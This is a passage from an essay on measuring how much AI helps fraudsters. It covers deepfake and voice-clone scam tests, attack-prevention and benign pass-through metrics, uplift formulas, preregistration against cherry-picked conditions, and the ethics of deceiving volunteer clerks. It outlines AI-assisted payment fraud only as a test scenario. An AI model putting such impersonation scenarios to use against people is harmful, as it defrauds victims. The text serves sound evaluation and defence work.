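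Evaluators can also learn from a small sample by studying each case in detail. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) puts more weight on how uplift comes about and how different people work with AI, while accepting that larger studies are more likely to capture what matters. In a fraud test, detailed recordings of 30 calls might show that clerks became suspicious when the caller refused a call-back. That finding would help a developer or a bank more than a slightly more precise success rate, but it couldn't show that the rate was below a threshold.

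Developers could also run fewer human tests. Vaccaro and colleagues propose predicting uplift for new models from their scores on cheaper benchmarks, and repeating the human experiment only as a spot check or when the prediction crosses a threshold. Developers would need a separate prediction for each condition, because attentive and hurried clerks may respond to different arguments. They would also still need human experiments to provide the initial data for these predictions.

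### A test of defences, turned round

Ho and colleagues have designed a realistic test of defences against deepfakes. They argue that a good benchmark score doesn't establish a detector's external validity, discussed earlier, or its consequential validity, which is whether correct detection prevents the harm.

A case from Japan illustrates the difference. An applicant for a job at an IT company apparently used AI to impersonate a real executive in a video interview, and withdrew after learning that the job required in-person attendance. Outside analysts judged the recording probably synthetic, but only afterwards, so even a perfect analysis of the video would not have helped stop the deception.

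Ho and colleagues therefore propose to score whole interactions. The attack prevention rate is the share of attacks that end without the target completing the harmful action. The benign pass-through rate is the share of genuine requests that go ahead without unnecessary interruption. Evaluators need both, since a system that blocked every call would prevent all attacks and make the phone useless. Each attack has matching genuine requests that are just as urgent or come from someone just as senior, so that a defence can't succeed by treating all urgency as fraud. The decision margin is the time between the intervention and the target's decision:

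m = t(decision) − t(intervention)

A positive margin means that the defence acted before it was too late.

How useful a defence is also depends on how rare attacks are. Ho and colleagues imagine 100,000 interactions, of which 100 (0.1%) are attacks. A defence that prevents 90% of attacks and lets 99% of genuine requests pass would stop 90 attacks and interrupt 999 genuine requests, so only 8.3% of its interventions would be justified. That share would be 47.6% if attacks made up 1% of interactions, and 0.9% if they made up 0.01%. A high proportion of unjustified interventions might be acceptable for a call-back before a large transfer, but hardly for blocking ordinary calls.

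The proposal has not been tried. Ho and colleagues describe it as conceptual and have released no benchmark. They also haven't shown that people would agree on how to label the signs of deception in a conversation, or that using those signs would work better than software that analyses only the media.

Still, a developer could use the same design to measure an attacker. Ho and colleagues would keep the attacks comparable and change the defence, from none at all to a combination of media analysis and conversation analysis. To test a model, the evaluator would keep the defence the same and change the attacker. The attacker's success rate is then one minus the attack prevention rate, and the uplift is

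uplift = prevention rate against humans − prevention rate against AI

If a firm's ordinary checks stop 70% of human attempts and 60% of the AI's, the uplift is 10 points.

The test would still need to include genuine requests, because an AI can do harm without making more frauds succeed. Suppose that a better voice clone forces clerks to question more callers to keep stopping 90% of attacks, and the benign pass-through rate falls from 99% to 95%. In the example with 100 attacks, the number of successful frauds would stay the same, but clerks would interrupt 4,995 genuine requests instead of 999, and fewer than 2% of their interventions would be justified.

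The evaluator could also measure the decision margin here, by recording when the clerk starts to check the request and when the clerk approves the payment. One model might leave the clerk half an hour to ring the bank, while another might get the payment approved before the clerk thinks of checking. These margins could reveal a growing danger before enough payments go through to show a difference in success rates.

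Without defences, the test measures what the model can do to an isolated person, while adding the firm's normal call-back rule brings it closer to measuring the harm that a release would cause. A developer should run both versions, because some targets work at firms without such rules, and a rule that stops today's model may fail against a later one that can also answer the call-back.

Ho and colleagues suggest drawing test cases from reported incidents, role-play by trained attackers, and conversations written by language models. Reported incidents are the most realistic, but they are few and rarely come with a full transcript. Generated conversations can add variety. But to measure an attacker's success, the evaluator needs role-play with people as targets, because the outcome of a written conversation is already fixed.

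### Arbitrary and convenient settings

This method may replace one arbitrary setting with seven. An evaluator who can't find out how often clerks are hurried will guess, and a result based on several guesses may look more scientific than it is. Testing a range of values shows whether the guesses matter. If the model stays below the threshold for every plausible set of weights, the evaluator doesn't need the exact ones. If it stays below for only some of them, the evaluator has learned which data to collect next. For a new kind of attack, however, there are no past victims to learn from, so even the range is a guess.

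Realistic conditions also make models harder to compare. If one developer tests with clerks on a Friday afternoon and another with students at home, their results can't show whose model is more dangerous. A common baseline and one or two standard degraded conditions would solve part of this problem, and each developer could add conditions that suit its own products. Testing the previous model alongside the new one would show whether a change came from the model or from the participants. But any standard set of conditions will become outdated as phone networks, workplaces and frauds change. If evaluators update it, they can't compare new results with older ones unless they run the old and new versions together for a while.

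The more serious risk is that someone chooses the settings to get a particular result. In the invented example, a developer in a hurry to release could pick the calm test and report 10%, while a campaigner could pick the worst case and report 40%, and both reports would be true. A developer could also use weak human fraudsters to exaggerate a model's ability, or strong ones to make its uplift look small.

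Preregistration makes it harder to change the conditions to suit the results. The evaluator files the conditions, weights, comparison groups and threshold before collecting data, and later reports any departures from the plan. Vaccaro and colleagues want national AI safety institutes to keep restricted registers of these plans and review the methods, since a public description of an effective fraud could help criminals. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* says the strength of a claim should depend on how far outsiders can check it. The levels of checking range from disclosure, through shared data and independent verification, to a repeat of the study.

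None of this guarantees sensible conditions. A developer can run small private trials, see which conditions favour the model, and then preregister those. Preregistering a plan to test only calm volunteers doesn't make it more realistic. An independent body could prevent this by choosing at least some of the conditions without telling the developer beforehand. The EU code requires outside evaluators in many cases, but it suggests 20 business days is enough for most evaluations. Recruiting hundreds of clerks and getting ethical approval could take longer, so the body would need to prepare its tests before it receives the model.

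Independent analysis of the results is also useful. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites a large social science project in which 74% of reanalyses reached the same broad conclusion as the original study, but only 34% came close to the same numbers. Such numerical disagreement is a particular problem for a rule that depends on whether a rate is 17.5% or 20%.

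### Deceiving and hurrying volunteers

A realistic test has to deceive participants, and often to rush them. Telling them exactly what will happen would change the result, but they can't fully consent if they don't know. Akbulut and colleagues dealt with this in a fairly typical way. An internal ethics committee chaired by independent academics supervised their studies, and afterwards participants watched a video, read an explanation and took a compulsory quiz to check that they had understood it.

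Such safeguards work well when the deception is about an imaginary supplement, but less well for a clerk who has just sent a large payment to a supposed criminal, even if the researchers stopped the transfer. The clerk may feel humiliated or fear for their job. Researchers can keep the names of those who paid from the employer, let people withdraw their data, and report distress in their published results. They can also ask for consent months before the test without saying when it will happen, though clerks who remember agreeing may still be unusually careful.

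Rushing participants is easier to justify ethically if the pressure is no greater than what people meet at work. It is hardly unethical to give them a normal Friday's tasks, but it would be unethical to threaten them with dismissal. Researchers can test two or three levels of mild pressure to see how quickly the deception's success rate rises with pressure, but they can't assume that the trend continues under severe pressure, which might make participants comply at once or convince them that something is wrong.

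Another option is a harmless substitute for the real action, such as approving a payment in a simulated accounts system. Vaccaro and colleagues propose accepting a substitute only if performance on it predicts performance on similar tasks, but they are inconsistent about how well it must predict. In their main text they suggest that it should explain at least 25% of the variation (a correlation of 0.5), while in their appendix they recommend a correlation of only 0.25 (about 6% of the variation). If the correlation were only 0.25, a low rate of simulated payments would be poor evidence that real clerks were safe.

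For fraud, researchers could check more directly whether a simulation is a good substitute for real conditions. If an employer already runs covert phishing exercises, its staff could also do a simulated payment task. If the people who approve simulated payments are also the ones who enter their passwords in the phishing exercise, the simulation has some value. But ethics committees would often exclude people with conditions such as dementia, whom fraudsters may seek out. For them, an evaluator may have to rely on records of real fraud and allow for a higher success rate than any experiment has measured.
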